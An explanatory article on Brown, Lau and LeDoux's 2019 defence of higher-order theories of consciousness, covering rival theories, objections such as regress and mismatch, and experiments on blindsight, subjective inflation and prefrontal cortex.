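# Brown, Lau and LeDoux's "Understanding the Higher-Order Approach to Consciousness" (2019)

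## What the article counts as a higher-order theory, and how the theories differ

*Understanding the Higher-Order Approach to Consciousness* is about what makes a mental state conscious. The philosopher Richard Brown and the neuroscientists Hakwan Lau and Joseph LeDoux published it as an opinion article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in September 2019. They defend higher-order theories of consciousness. According to these theories, a brain can register a red apple without anyone experiencing red, and the experience arises only when the mind also monitors or represents its own registering in some way. Each author has his own higher-order theory, and the three theories conflict.

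By consciousness, Brown, Lau and LeDoux mean phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience, which is different from being awake and responsive. They use the standard explanation from the philosopher Thomas Nagel that a creature is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature, for the creature itself.

One motivation for higher-order theories comes from the philosopher David Armstrong's example of a driver who "comes to" after miles on automatic pilot and remembers nothing of the road. The driver must have been seeing, or the car would have crashed. The natural explanation of what that seeing lacked, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* (2001), is that the driver was not aware of seeing. The example is only suggestive, since the driver may have experienced the road dimly and forgotten it at once.

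Brown, Lau and LeDoux wrote the article because they thought critics had misunderstood the view. They titled the preprint *The Misunderstood Higher-Order Approach to Consciousness* and organised it as a numbered list of misconceptions, among them that the approach is a single theory, that it equates consciousness with confidence in one's own judgments, and that it is a variant of global workspace theory. In the preprint they also say that "few arguments apply to the entire family of theories". This claim helps their defence only if some version of the theory escapes every serious objection, so it is worth checking objection by objection.

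### Two conditions

According to Brown and colleagues, a higher-order theorist must hold that a first-order representation (a representation of the world or the body, such as the visual system's representation of a red apple) is not enough for experience. The theorist must also hold that experience requires some inner awareness of being in that first-order state.

Recurrent processing theory doesn't count as a higher-order theory. On this view, which the article calls the local recurrency view, feedback loops within the brain's sensory areas are enough for experience, so nothing else has to monitor or represent the visual state.

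Global workspace theory is harder to classify. It holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems, such as those for memory, language and movement, so early sensory activity alone is not enough on this theory either. But the other systems receive essentially the same signal, boosted and stabilised, and the theory's proponents don't require a new representation *about* the signal. Brown and colleagues therefore class global workspace theory as first-order.

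The inner-awareness condition rests on the transitivity principle, according to which a state is conscious only if its subject is in some way aware of being in it. In their glossary, Brown and colleagues first put this negatively (if you are in no way aware of seeing red, you do not consciously experience red) and call the positive version the "converse". It is actually the contrapositive, so the two are equivalent. Weisberg and Rosenthal (2025), in *Higher-order theories of consciousness*, add that the awareness has to seem direct, with no inference or testimony behind it that you can notice. If a trusted friend tells you that you are jealous, you become aware of your jealousy, but the jealousy may stay unconscious.

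Weisberg and Rosenthal treat the principle as common sense that any theory must explain, and they point out that first-order theorists rarely deny it. A workspace theorist can agree that people are aware of their conscious states. First-order and higher-order theorists disagree about whether that awareness helps explain consciousness.

The philosopher Daniel Stoljar does not accept the step from Nagel's phrase to the principle. He argues that a state is phenomenally conscious if being in it makes the subject feel some way, whether or not the subject is aware of the state. Weisberg and Rosenthal answer that unconscious anxiety can change someone's mood without there being anything it is like to be in that anxiety. Stoljar could plausibly reply that if the anxiety changes how the person feels, it is conscious in the sense that matters. Much of the case for higher-order theories depends on who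 is right, and neither side has an argument that the other must accept.

### The theories side by side

Several older versions have lost ground. Locke, on a common reading, and later Armstrong took inner awareness to be a kind of inner perception, but nobody has found a neural implementation of an inner sense. The philosopher Peter Carruthers proposed that a first-order state need only be *available* to higher-order mechanisms. Weisberg and Rosenthal object that a minute ago you were disposed to notice the feeling in your left foot, and the disposition did not make you aware of it. Brown and colleagues leave both versions out of their comparison table, which sets five other higher-order theories beside their rivals. In compact form:

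| Theory | Is first-order content re-represented? | Complex thoughts required? | Concepts involved? | What consciousness is for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-order thought theory (Rosenthal) | Yes, in a different format | Yes | Yes | Little assumed |
| HOROR (Brown) | Yes, possibly in a different format | Not clear | Yes | Whatever the right higher-order representations turn out to do |
| Perceptual reality monitoring (Lau) | No | No, mere indexes | No | Forming subjectively justified beliefs |
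| Multi-state hierarchical model (LeDoux) | Yes, from many kinds of lower-order state | No, but they can result | Yes, as schemas | Thoughts, memories, feelings and beliefs about the world and oneself |
| Radical plasticity thesis (Cleeremans) | Yes, in a different format | No | Typically no | Controlling behaviour and learning in new situations |
| *Rival:* recurrent processing theory | No | No | No | Minimal |
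| *Rival:* global workspace theory | Passed on, not necessarily re-represented | No | No | Sharing and stabilising information |

None of the five higher-order theories requires explicit metacognition, such as deliberately rating one's own confidence. The only theory listed in the article that does is a hybrid of global workspace theory and metacognition, which is not covered here.

The "yes" under complex thoughts for higher-order thought theory looks odd, given that Brown, Lau and LeDoux complain about critics who over-intellectualise the view. According to a note under the original table, the question is whether everyday experience involves many thought-like representations at any one moment. This helps a little, because the question is more about quantity than sophistication.

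Lau's theory, like recurrent processing theory, gets a "no" on re-representation. It qualifies as higher-order only because Brown and colleagues require that the first-order state be "monitored or meta-represented", and monitoring a state need not involve describing it. Weisberg and Rosenthal use a stricter standard. They point out that Lau does not endorse the transitivity principle, and they doubt that tagging a signal makes a subject aware of anything. They class Lau's theory as one of several "related views", along with HOROR and LeDoux's model. By this standard, all three authors' own theories are at best borderline examples of the approach they defend.

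LeDoux's model differs from the others mainly in its inputs. Its lower-order states include memories, concepts and bodily signals as well as perceptions, and the brain integrates them with information about the self. LeDoux worked with Brown on a HOROR account of emotion in 2017 but has since changed position. A review with the same title as LeDoux's later book, *The Four Realms of Existence. A New Theory of Being Human*, quotes LeDoux as holding that the higher-order state "is not itself consciously experienced", a view LeDoux now shares with Rosenthal rather than Brown. The psychologist Axel Cleeremans proposes that the brain learns to be conscious by redescribing its own first-order states to itself. Cleeremans first called this the radical plasticity thesis, and *Learning to Be Conscious*, written with Achoui and colleagues, sets out a successor account.

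### One red square, three accounts

Suppose someone looks at a red square. On higher-order thought theory, the visual system forms a state that represents a red square, and that state is unconscious by itself. It becomes conscious when a thought-like state, "I am seeing a red square", automatically arises and makes the viewer aware of being in the visual state. The thought usually stays unconscious, but it determines what the experience is like. If it doesn't match the visual state, things seem to the viewer the way the thought represents them.

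Brown and colleagues use the same example to present one argument for the theory, which is that a person who says "I see a red square" is reporting the higher-order thought. That would explain why people can report their conscious states but not their unconscious ones. To report an unconscious state, you would need a higher-order thought about it, and having that thought would make the state conscious.

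HOROR, short for "higher-order representation of a representation", keeps both states but counts the higher-order one as phenomenally conscious, even though the viewer is not aware of being in it. The content of that state again determines what the experience is like. Brown argues that the higher-order state should count as the conscious one because it accounts for what it is like to see the square. Weisberg and Rosenthal find it strange that, on this view, there is nothing it is like to be in pain, only something it is like to represent oneself as being in pain. They concede that the dispute may be largely terminological, but Brown (2025) contests this in *Consciousness as representing one's mind*.

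According to the perceptual reality monitoring theory, the visual state represents the red square's colour and shape, and no other state represents them again. A separate mechanism, which Lau models on the adversarial networks used in machine learning, distinguishes genuine perceptual signals from noise and imagination. When it marks the current signal as reliable, the visual state is conscious and the viewer experiences the square. The mark determines whether the viewer has an experience of really seeing. Someone who merely imagined a red square might have much the same visual content with a different mark.

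### Do the theories demand too much thought?

The most common objection to higher-order theories is that they make consciousness too sophisticated. Critics say a newborn or a dog surely feels pain without thinking "I am in pain".

Brown and colleagues answer partly by using the terms in a less demanding sense. Introspection normally means deliberately attending to one's own experience, but the higher-order state they have in mind forms passively and unconsciously, and the "I" in it implies no conscious self. The concept of *seeing* that such a thought needs might be innate or quite simple, and some higher-order theorists doubt that the theory needs concepts at all.

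Carruthers's version of the objection is that a visual scene is so detailed that representing it all again would take an enormous number of thoughts. Rosenthal answers that a few comparative concepts, such as "bluer than", can cover many shades. Weisberg and Rosenthal add that people may be aware of less than they suppose. For example, you can see a dense grove of trees at the edge of vision as a group without making out each tree's colour and shape.

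The complaint applies to higher-order thought theory, to some extent to HOROR, and to LeDoux's model insofar as it relies on schemas. It doesn't apply to Lau's theory or the radical plasticity thesis, which need neither thoughts nor, typically, concepts. For the theories it does apply to, the reply is incomplete. Brown and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much processing a higher-order thought takes, so they can say only that it takes "less than critics presume". They therefore leave open which animals are conscious, but suggest that other primates may have higher-order awareness of what they perceive or remember, while perhaps only humans are aware of themselves as the owners of an experience.

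### The regress

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) still lists an infinite regress among the standing criticisms of higher-order thought theory. If a visual state needs a higher-order thought to be conscious, that thought may need a further thought about it, and so on.

According to higher-order thought theory, the higher-order thought does not have to be conscious, so it needs no further thought about it and there is no infinite regress. A third-order state occurs only when someone introspects and becomes aware of the higher-order thought itself. To support the idea that an unconscious state can make a person aware of something, Weisberg and Rosenthal cite subliminal priming, in which people represent a stimulus without consciously perceiving it.

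One objection to this answer is that thinking about a rock does not make the rock conscious, so it is unclear why representing a visual state should make that state conscious. Weisberg and Rosenthal reply that the higher-order thought ascribes a state to oneself, and nobody can be in a "rock state". A person can, however, be in a state of metabolising bilirubin in the liver. For this case, they claim that liver states cannot trigger the right kind of spontaneous awareness. That may be true, but it makes the explanation depend partly on how people happen to be built.

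HOROR needs a different answer to the regress because it treats the higher-order state as itself conscious. Brown blocks the regress by denying that the subject must be aware of that state, so he gives up the principle that subjects are aware of all their conscious states. Weisberg and Rosenthal object that this leaves no higher-order mechanism to explain why the higher-order state is conscious. Lau's theory avoids the regress because nobody claims that the reliability mark is an experience.

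### Mismatch

The philosopher Ned Block raised the most serious objection in a 2011 paper, *The higher-order approach to consciousness is defunct*. Because representations can be wrong, the visual system could represent red while the higher-order state represents the person as seeing green. If the higher-order state determines what the experience is like, the person experiences green, and the visual state plays no part in explaining that experience. In the extreme "empty" case, there is a higher-order state but no visual state at all.

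Weisberg and Rosenthal lay out the contradiction that seems to follow:

1. A conscious state is one that the subject is aware of being in.
2. In the empty case, the state the subject seems to be in does not exist.
3. A state that does not exist cannot be conscious, so the subject has no conscious state.
4. Yet for the subject everything is just as it would be in ordinary seeing, so the subject does have a conscious state.

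One possible reply is that empty cases never happen, perhaps because a higher-order state cannot form without feedback from a first-order one. Weisberg and Rosenthal rightly find this irrelevant, since the question is what explains the experience even when everything goes well. They instead deny step 3, arguing that a person can be aware of a visual state that is not there in the same sense that Macbeth is aware of a dagger that is not there. They accept the consequence that "one can be in a conscious state that does not exist", which many readers will find hard to believe.

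HOROR avoids the contradiction because it identifies the conscious state with the higher-order one, which exists in every case. This is an advantage over Rosenthal's version and the best reason to think that the difference between them is more than verbal. Lau's theory avoids the contradiction for a different reason. A reliability mark doesn't represent colour, so it cannot represent green when the visual system represents red. Noise or imagery can still be wrongly marked as perception, but the content of the experience then matches a first-order state that does exist. Brown (2019), in *Consciousness, Higher-Order Theories of*, sorts the theories along similar lines. On relational models, awareness makes the first-order state itself conscious, while on non-relational models the higher-order state alone determines what the experience is like.

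Brown and colleagues try to turn the objection into support for higher-order theories by treating mismatch as an empirical prediction. They say there should be cases in which experience changes along with the higher-order state while first-order content stays the same, and that some evidence already supports this. Weisberg and Rosenthal disagree. They hold that higher-order theories allow misrepresentation but do not predict that it ever occurs, though finding it would strongly support the theories.

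The two papers are partly about different claims. Every theory in the family implies that experience can change while first-order content stays constant, including Lau's, in which a change in the mark is enough to change the experience. Only theories that put the content in the higher-order state allow the much stronger claim that a person can experience green while the visual system represents red. Block's objection is to this stronger claim, so evidence for the weaker one does not answer it.

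Weisberg and Rosenthal cite change blindness, in which people miss an obvious change in a picture, as evidence for the bold claim. It can seem to viewers that they see the old feature while their visual systems register the new one. A first-order theorist could answer that a trace of the old feature survives somewhere in the visual system and that the experience matches this trace.

### ETHOS

A large project called ETHOS (Empirical Tests of Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness) is now trying to settle such questions by experiment. It began in summer 2024 under Cleeremans and the neuroscientist Stephen Fleming of University College London. The funder's grant page, *Empirical tests of higher-order theories of consciousness (HOTTEST)*, lists an award of $3,464,328 running to September 2028. The project is an adversarial collaboration, in which proponents of competing theories design the tests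 together. Fleming's own theory treats reports of awareness as inferences about a model of one's own perception. Because he and Cleeremans both have theories under test, neither runs the experiments.

ETHOS tests two disagreements. The first is between sparse and rich theories. In the Templeton World Charity Foundation's *How ETHOS* (2025), Fleming explains it using an apple. On a sparse theory, the apple's roundness and redness stay in the visual system, and a higher-order state points to them as a strong, reliable signal. On a rich theory, the higher-order state also contains the roundness and redness. The second disagreement is about whether the higher-order state can misrepresent the first-order one, as in Block's red and green example.

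There are three experiments:

- Rachel Denison at Boston University and Megan Peters at the University of California, Irvine, use perceptual adaptation, the way prolonged exposure to a stimulus alters later perception, to separate rich from sparse theories.
- Nadine Dijkstra at University College London and Jorge Morales at Northeastern University use brain imaging to compare perception with imagination.
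- Zoltan Dienes at the University of Sussex uses hypnotic suggestion, for instance to make a red apple look green, to test for misrepresentation.

The hypnosis experiment bears most directly on Block's objection, but a clean result will be hard to get. If the suggestion also changes activity in the visual system, a first-order theorist can explain the green experience without any mismatch. The team would have to show that the visual system still represents red while the person experiences green and isn't just reporting it.

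In 2025 and the first half of 2026, the project produced groundwork and has not yet decided between the theories. Posts by ARC ETHOS, the project's own account, mention preprints by Dienes and Peter Lush that prepare the hypnosis study. The most developed results concern what people mean when they call a mental image vivid. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About Vividness*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked people to imagine everyday objects, rate the vividness, and then reproduce the image's sharpness, opacity and colour saturation on an abstract pattern. In two experiments with 200 people each, people differed widely in which properties went with which rating. Yet when another 100 people later rated real pictures, pictures built from the group's average properties tracked their original vividness ratings even better than pictures built from their own.

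*A novel approach to characterizing the visual dimensions of mental imagery vividness* (Yurdakul, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains that higher-order theorists disagree about what vividness is. It may be the reality-monitoring signal itself, which is the same whatever one is looking at, or it may be a separate higher-order dimension. An earlier brain-imaging study, *Identifying content-invariant neural signatures of perceptual vividness*, gives the single-signal idea some support. It reports that the brain codes vividness in a similar way across different stimuli, in visual, parietal and frontal areas. A sparse theorist would expect this result, but a rich theorist can also accept it and add that the brain keeps a detailed higher-order copy of the stimulus, which these analyses did not test for.

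## Predictions that separate higher-order theories from their rivals

Brown, Lau and LeDoux's case against first-order theories depends on finding situations in which experience changes while whatever the rival theory relies on stays the same. Step by step, the argument is:

1. According to the rival theory, some factor settles what a person experiences. For recurrent processing theory the factor is activity in sensory areas, and for global workspace theory it is what the brain broadcasts.
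2. In some pair of cases, that factor is the same.
3. The person's experience differs between the two cases.
4. So the factor doesn't settle experience. Something else does, most plausibly a higher-order state.

The second premise is a problem in all four kinds of case that Brown and colleagues use. Experimenters can match people's performance on a task, but no rival theory claims that good performance is what makes a state conscious. Equal performance is only indirect evidence of an equal sensory signal or an equal broadcast, and it can be weak evidence.

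### Equal performance

Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, have blindsight: they deny seeing anything in part of their visual field, yet guess what is there much better than chance, sometimes scoring above 80%. A workspace theorist has to hold that the signal never reached the workspace and that some local pathway guided the guess. Brown and colleagues accept that such pathways may exist, but ask what broadcasting is for if a local pathway can guide behavior without it. If a higher-order state is instead what makes vision conscious, unconscious vision can have all the first-order machinery of ordinary vision, which would explain why it can be so capable.

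In blindsight, though, some of that machinery is damaged. A recurrent processing theorist can argue that the lesion broke the feedback loops that experience requires. Brown and colleagues point out that some patients with the same kind of damage still have visual experiences. This counts against the claim that feedback must reach the primary visual cortex, but Victor Lamme, the neuroscientist who proposed the theory, has dropped that claim. He said so in a 2022 public debate between theorists of consciousness, which Mudrik, Boly and colleagues describe in *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (2025).

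It is also unclear that blindsight patients experience nothing. *Seeing without Seeing?* describes a patient, GR, who called only 7 of 33 items in her damaged field "seen" when she had to choose between "seen" and "not seen". When she rated clarity on a graded scale instead, her answers were more accurate for the items she saw more clearly, in both the damaged and healthy fields. Blindsight may be weak conscious vision in people who are reluctant to call it seeing. *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* extends this interpretation to many other reports of unconscious perception.

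Studying healthy volunteers avoids the problem of brain damage. *Relative blindsight in normal observers and the neural correlate of visual consciousness* (2006), by Lau and the neuroscientist Richard Passingham, is the best-known attempt to hold performance fixed while awareness changes. Volunteers briefly saw a square or a diamond, then a mask that fitted around its outline. They reported which shape it was and whether they had seen it or just guessed. With this kind of mask, accuracy is high at very short delays between shape and mask, drops at longer ones, and then recovers, so two different delays can produce the same accuracy. Lau and Passingham found such a pair at 33 and 100 milliseconds. Accuracy was about the same at both, but at the shorter delay volunteers more often said they had guessed.

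Lau and Passingham compared brain activity at the two delays using functional MRI. Bownds (2006) reproduces the main results in *Brain correlates of visual consciousness*. Only the mid-dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, towards the front of the brain, was more active at the longer delay. Parietal activity did not differ significantly between the delays, even at liberal statistical thresholds. Correct answers were accompanied by more activity than incorrect ones across a wide network that included parietal cortex. Lau and Passingham suggested that some of the parietal activity in earlier studies of consciousness had reflected good performance rather than awareness.

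Jannati and Di Lollo (2012) replicated the difference in reports in *Relative blindsight arises from a criterion confound in metacontrast masking*, repeating the task with 30 students at nearly the same delays. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the delays (p = .57), but students answered "seen" significantly less often at the shorter one (p < .005).

But Jannati and Di Lollo argue that people judged different things at the two delays. At the shorter delay, the target and mask fuse into one image, leaving four small black triangles from which a viewer can infer the shape. At the longer delay, the viewer sees the shape itself. To remove this difference, Jannati and Di Lollo had 22 new volunteers find a missing dot, a task that offers the same cue at every delay. They found two pairs of delays with equal accuracy, and within each pair people answered "seen" about equally often.

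If Jannati and Di Lollo are right, Lau and Passingham's experiment matched accuracy without matching first-order content. A first-order theorist would then expect experience to differ, since seeing four triangles differs from seeing a diamond. *Absolute and relative blindsight*, by Balsdon and Azzopardi, disputes the third premise instead. In their replication, the effect vanished when they measured performance and awareness in ways that remove response bias. Brown and colleagues cite the original experiment as support but don't discuss either critique, although Jannati and Di Lollo had published theirs seven years earlier.

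Matching performance is still good practice, because if an experiment changes both sensitivity and awareness, nobody can tell which of them produced the difference in the brain. Fleming, who cited the 2019 article when he presented higher-order theories in the 2022 debate, pointed out that thermometers and cameras are sensitive to their surroundings but presumably not conscious.

Equal performance is only weak evidence against global workspace theory, however. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, its leading proponent, set out the theory in the same debate but didn't address the 2019 article. Dehaene expects specialised pathways to process information very deeply without consciousness. Broadcasting the information lets a person use it more flexibly, by naming it, remembering it or combining it with information from elsewhere. The theory therefore doesn't imply that people who consciously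 see a shape will be better at choosing between a square and a diamond. A counterexample would be someone who can use information just as flexibly without experiencing it.

Some evidence suggests that broadcast can vary while behaviour stays the same. *Distinct cortical codes and temporal dynamics for conscious and unconscious percepts* compares seen and unseen targets whose location people reported equally well. Information about location spread through much of the cortex in both cases, but from about 270 milliseconds, extra information appeared in upper parietal and frontal regions only when people saw the target. Workspace theorists could interpret this as broadcasting, and higher-order theorists as re-representation.

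### Equal broadcast

Brown and colleagues' memory example challenges global workspace theory more directly. In it, people have to hold a few abstract shapes in mind for several seconds and then answer questions about them. Some picture the shapes vividly, while others have nothing like a visual experience during the delay and answer just as well. The information seems to be globally available in both cases, so availability can't explain why only some people have the imagery. Richer input from the eyes isn't an adequate explanation either, because dreams and hallucinations are vivid without it.

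The argument is weakest in assuming that the same information is available in both cases. One person might hold a picture of a shape and another a description, such as "a lopsided star", and both could answer the question. Dehaene holds that workspace neurons encode even fine visual detail when a person attends to it, so he can predict that vivid imagers broadcast more visual detail. The person without imagery is also aware of remembering the shapes, so the example bears at most on what makes a conscious state *visual*, and doesn't show that broadcast information can be wholly unconscious. Brown and colleagues claim only that such cases raise questions for the workspace theory.

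Brown, Lau and LeDoux also object that some workspace theorists treat access to information as all that experiments can study. They cite a 2006 paper that Dehaene co-wrote, and acknowledge a possible exception from 2018. They say higher-order theories are about experience itself. By 2022, at least, this contrast did not fit Dehaene, who said that his theory aims to explain both which processes are conscious and what a person experiences at a given moment. Mudrik and colleagues say that both workspace and higher-order theorists treat people's reports as evidence about experience, not as the thing to be explained.

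The two sides agree about some of the most disputed cases. In inattentional blindness, people who are busy with one task fail to notice something in plain view. Lamme thinks they experience it but can't report it, while Dehaene and Fleming think they don't experience it. Lamme complained that choosing between such views becomes "almost a matter of taste", because each theory supplies its own criterion for which states are conscious.

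Shea and Frith's *The global workspace needs metacognition*, which appeared a few months before the article, proposed adding metacognition to workspace theory. This is the hybrid in Brown and colleagues' table, and they don't count it as a higher-order theory. That seems too quick, given that Lau's theory qualifies through monitoring alone. If the hybrid's metacognition is necessary for experience, the hybrid is very close to Lau's theory, and the remaining question is whether experience *also* needs broadcasting. If metacognition only makes conscious information more useful, the original dispute remains. Lau had separated broadcasting from self-monitoring in a 2017 review with Dehaene and Sid Kouider.

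Brain recordings may not separate the theories easily. Workspace theorists predict "ignition", a sudden surge of activity across the brain when a stimulus becomes conscious. Fleming's higher-order model produces a similar surge for a different reason. When the sensory representation is precise, the stimulus produces larger prediction errors (mismatches between what the brain expected and what arrived), which spread through the system. Finding ignition is therefore not enough to show that broadcasting makes a state conscious.

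### Richness at the edge of vision

The visual world seems detailed and colourful out to the edges, although vision is much poorer away from the centre of gaze. In a related observation, people who glimpse a large array of items often say they saw all of it but can report only a few items. Block concludes that they experienced more than they could access, or that experience "overflows" access, which would count against both workspace and higher-order theories.

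Lamme defended the same conclusion in 2022. In his change blindness experiments, people see two arrays that differ in one item. They are much better at spotting the difference if a cue points to that item before the second array appears. Lamme infers that they had a detailed representation of the first array and that the second one overwrote it. The cue's benefit shows that the detail was present in the visual system, but the theories disagree about whether people experienced it before the cue.

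Brown and colleagues answer the overflow argument with subjective inflation. The sensory representation may be sparse, but a higher-order state misrepresents it as rich. In filling-in, by contrast, the visual system adds the missing detail at the first-order level. Both can happen together. Inflation would also count against the workspace theory, since people would have a rich experience without broadcasting the details. A workspace theorist could reply that the brain broadcasts a crude summary, such as "lots of detail over there".

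The article is not quite consistent about what inflation does. At one point it describes the experience as richer than the first-order states, which is what a higher-order theorist should say. Soon afterwards it describes subjects as taking themselves to have a detailed experience when "their conscious experience lacks this richness". On HOROR, representing yourself as having a rich experience is enough to have one, so the second description can't be right. *An embarrassment of richnesses* makes a similar point about experiments in which people report a striped pattern that isn't there. If inflation explains those reports, the people have an illusory experience of stripes, so their experience is different but not poorer.

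### Changed experience or changed answers?

Most evidence for inflation comes from signal detection experiments. In an invented example, the visual system produces some amount of evidence on each trial that a stimulus is present. This evidence averages 0 on blank trials and 1 on stimulus trials, with normally distributed noise whose standard deviation is 1. Sensitivity is the gap between the two averages, so it is 1 at both the centre and the periphery. The person answers "yes" when the evidence exceeds a criterion, which is 0.5 at the centre and 0.2 in the periphery.

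| | Criterion | "Yes" on blank trials (false alarms) | "Yes" on stimulus trials (hits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0.5 | 31% | 69% |
| Periphery | 0.2 | 42% | 79% |

The person says "yes" more often in the periphery whether or not anything is there. At least three explanations fit these numbers equally well:

- Evidence between 0.2 and 0.5 looks like a stimulus in the periphery but not at the centre. This is inflation.
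- It looks the same in both places, and the person is simply more willing to say "yes" about the periphery. This is response bias.
- The criterion is 0.5 everywhere, but the visual system produces 0.3 more evidence on every peripheral trial. This is a first-order change, as in filling-in.

Real experiments show the same pattern. In a 2015 study, Solovey and colleagues raised the contrast of peripheral stimuli until people were as sensitive to them as to central ones, but people still said "yes" more often in the periphery. *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?* describes a similar bias when people judged the colour of pedestrians' clothes during simulated driving. It also describes a model by Winter and Peters in which the bias arises because the observer misjudges how noisy peripheral signals are. The pattern may not be universal, since another study is titled *Underconfidence in peripheral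 vision*.

Replying to an earlier chapter by Lau and Brown, Block objected that such results might show only response bias. Brown and colleagues answer him in the 2019 article's box on inflation. They argue that people should be able to correct a mere response strategy, yet the bias persists after extensive training with feedback.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. In the invented example, with equal numbers of blank and stimulus trials, moving the peripheral criterion from 0.2 to the ideal 0.5 would raise accuracy only from about 68% to 69%, so feedback would give people almost no reason to change their habit. The incentive could be larger in a real experiment, but anyone who relies on the feedback argument needs to show that it was.

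Two months after the article, Abid (2019) published *Deflating inflation*, a critique of the inflation experiments by Lau's group. It adds that many biases, such as superstitions, resist feedback without being perceptual. Knotts, Michel and Odegaard (2020) reply in *Defending subjective inflation* that superstition is unlikely to affect a simple visual task, and that an illusion is the better comparison, because knowing that two lines are equal doesn't make them look equal. They claim only that this at least marginally favors a change in perception as the explanation.

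They also cite experiments in which changing the excitability of early visual cortex made animals or people respond "yes" more readily without changing their sensitivity. These results suggest that some biases are perceptual, but they support the third explanation above at least as well as the first, and the third doesn't help higher-order theorists. Abid had already raised this dilemma. If the bias arises after perception, it may have nothing to do with experience, and if it arises within perception, it is hard to distinguish from filling-in.

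Knotts and colleagues try to distinguish them by comparing inflation to seeing a square partly hidden behind a disc. You sense that the hidden corner is there without seeing its colour or edges. The comparison is helpful, but it fits badly with the article. The article introduces inflation to explain why people seem to see vivid colour in the periphery, and sensing that colour is present is different from experiencing colour.

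Block's other objection is that peripheral colour vision isn't weak if experimenters enlarge the stimuli to suit the coarser periphery. Brown and colleagues answer that objects in real life don't grow when they move to the edge of vision. That matters for small objects, such as a distant berry, but much of the periphery is filled by large things, such as sky, walls and grass, for which the visual system may supply enough colour by itself. Inflation would then be needed only for finer detail, and only if people do seem to experience it.

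### The joint experiments by He, Block and Chalmers

The neuroscientist Biyu He leads an adversarial collaboration with Block and the philosopher David Chalmers to test these claims. It compares HOROR and perceptual reality monitoring with recurrent processing theory, whereas ETHOS compares higher-order theories with each other. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *An Adversarial Collaboration to Test Predictions of First-Order and Higher-Order Theories* lists a grant of $3,230,000 starting in December 2020.

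The first experiment, which Denison and Peters run at the same universities as their ETHOS work, tests whether activity in visual cortex still tracks experience in peripheral vision once performance is equal. In Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Testing Predictions of First-Order and Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* (February 2025), Block, inflation's best-known critic, conceded of the early behavioural work, "There is peripheral inflation." Biyu He was more cautious, describing the results as weak and inconclusive support for higher-order theory.

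The second experiment, run by Biyu He and Jan Brascamp of Michigan State University, uses change blindness. People may miss a change because their experience is sparse, which the collaborators associate with higher-order theories. Or, as Block suggests, they may experience the changing features without conceptualising them well enough to compare them. The researchers test whether prefrontal activity still tracks experience after they control for brain activity that follows perception. If it doesn't, that is a serious problem for higher-order theories. If it does, that challenges first-order theories, but a first-order theorist could still say that the experience causes the prefrontal activity rather than the reverse.

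The early behavioural findings concern pictures that change so slowly that nothing draws attention to the change. Across three experiments, people who missed the change had at least two memories of the display. One was precise but short-lived, and the other lasted longer but was too coarse to distinguish the stages of the change. A failure to compare the memories may therefore not explain why people missed the change, because neither memory would have helped much. Biyu He said that these findings did not decide between the theories either.

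In February 2025 the brain imaging was still under way, and Biyu He expected it to provide the most conclusive evidence. For the peripheral experiment, imaging could separate explanations that behaviour alone can't distinguish. If visual cortex responds more strongly whenever people report more in the periphery, that would favour a first-order change over inflation. If it doesn't, a first-order change becomes less likely, but response bias remains possible, so a higher-order theorist would still have to show that people's experience had changed as well as their answers.

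## What the article claims about the prefrontal cortex

According to Brown and colleagues, the higher-order approach holds that a mind needs some awareness of its own states to be conscious. It is a separate, empirical hypothesis that the human prefrontal cortex (PFC), the front part of the frontal lobes, plays a key part in providing this awareness. Critics often treat evidence against a role for the PFC as evidence against higher-order theories. Brown and colleagues reject this inference because the approach is "not about PFC per se".

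Because of this distinction, higher-order theories could still be true if some other part of the brain turned out to do the monitoring, but they would lose most of their evidence from neuroscience.

In *The role of Prefrontal cortex in conscious perception*, Malach contrasts higher-order theories with global workspace theory, on which the prefrontal cortex is a major hub for every conscious experience. On higher-order theories, it has the more specialised job of reflecting on or evaluating other states, though the details differ by theory. On higher-order thought theory, prefrontal activity makes the person aware of the visual state. On HOROR, that activity is itself the experience, and on perceptual reality monitoring, it only indexes the visual state. In *Conscious Perception and the Prefrontal Cortex*, Michel compares the prefrontal cortex on this last kind of view to a light switch, which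 shows whether the light is on but not what is in the room.

### The proposed network

The article's model builds on Lau and Rosenthal's 2011 proposal that the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (the upper outer part) and the frontal pole (the very front) represent states of the visual system. Brown and colleagues add the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex (the lower outer part) to cover the other external senses. They also suggest that the frontal pole may be a source of the further representation that Rosenthal thinks introspection requires.

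Emotions, memories and the sense of self need other inputs. Areas on the inner surface of the prefrontal cortex and in the insula, a buried fold of cortex, receive signals from memory, conceptual and subcortical circuits as well as from the senses. The article's third box offers several ways to fit them in:

- These areas build lower-order states, which the lateral and polar areas then represent. A prefrontal area can therefore be lower-order relative to this network, however sophisticated its own processing is.
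- They belong to the higher-order network, and all the lower-order inputs come from outside the prefrontal cortex.
- The network has no fixed membership, and the brain recruits whichever areas the situation calls for.
- The network extends into the parietal or temporal lobes.

The three options predict different effects from damage to the inner surface. It should deprive the network of emotional material on the first option and impair the network itself on the second, but on the third other areas might take over. Until higher-order theorists choose one option, most results from damage to a single area will fit at least one of them.

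### Fear and the amygdala

Fear is the article's main example of an experience that needs these extra inputs. Many researchers have looked for it in the amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe that responds to threats. But in experiments, threats can activate the amygdala and trigger bodily responses unconsciously, and participants don't report a matching emotion even when asked. Electrical stimulation of the amygdala reliably produces bodily responses but rarely a feeling, and when it does produce one, the feeling might come from activity that spreads elsewhere. People with amygdala damage can still report emotions, including fear.

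Brown and colleagues conclude that conscious fear may be a higher-order state in the cortex, with the amygdala's defensive circuits supplying only some of its inputs. They think this might explain why anti-anxiety drugs have been disappointing. Developers tested the drugs' effects on animal behaviour that subcortical circuits control, but patients wanted to feel less afraid. Treatment may have to target the defensive circuits and the higher-order mechanisms separately, because either could reinstate the other.

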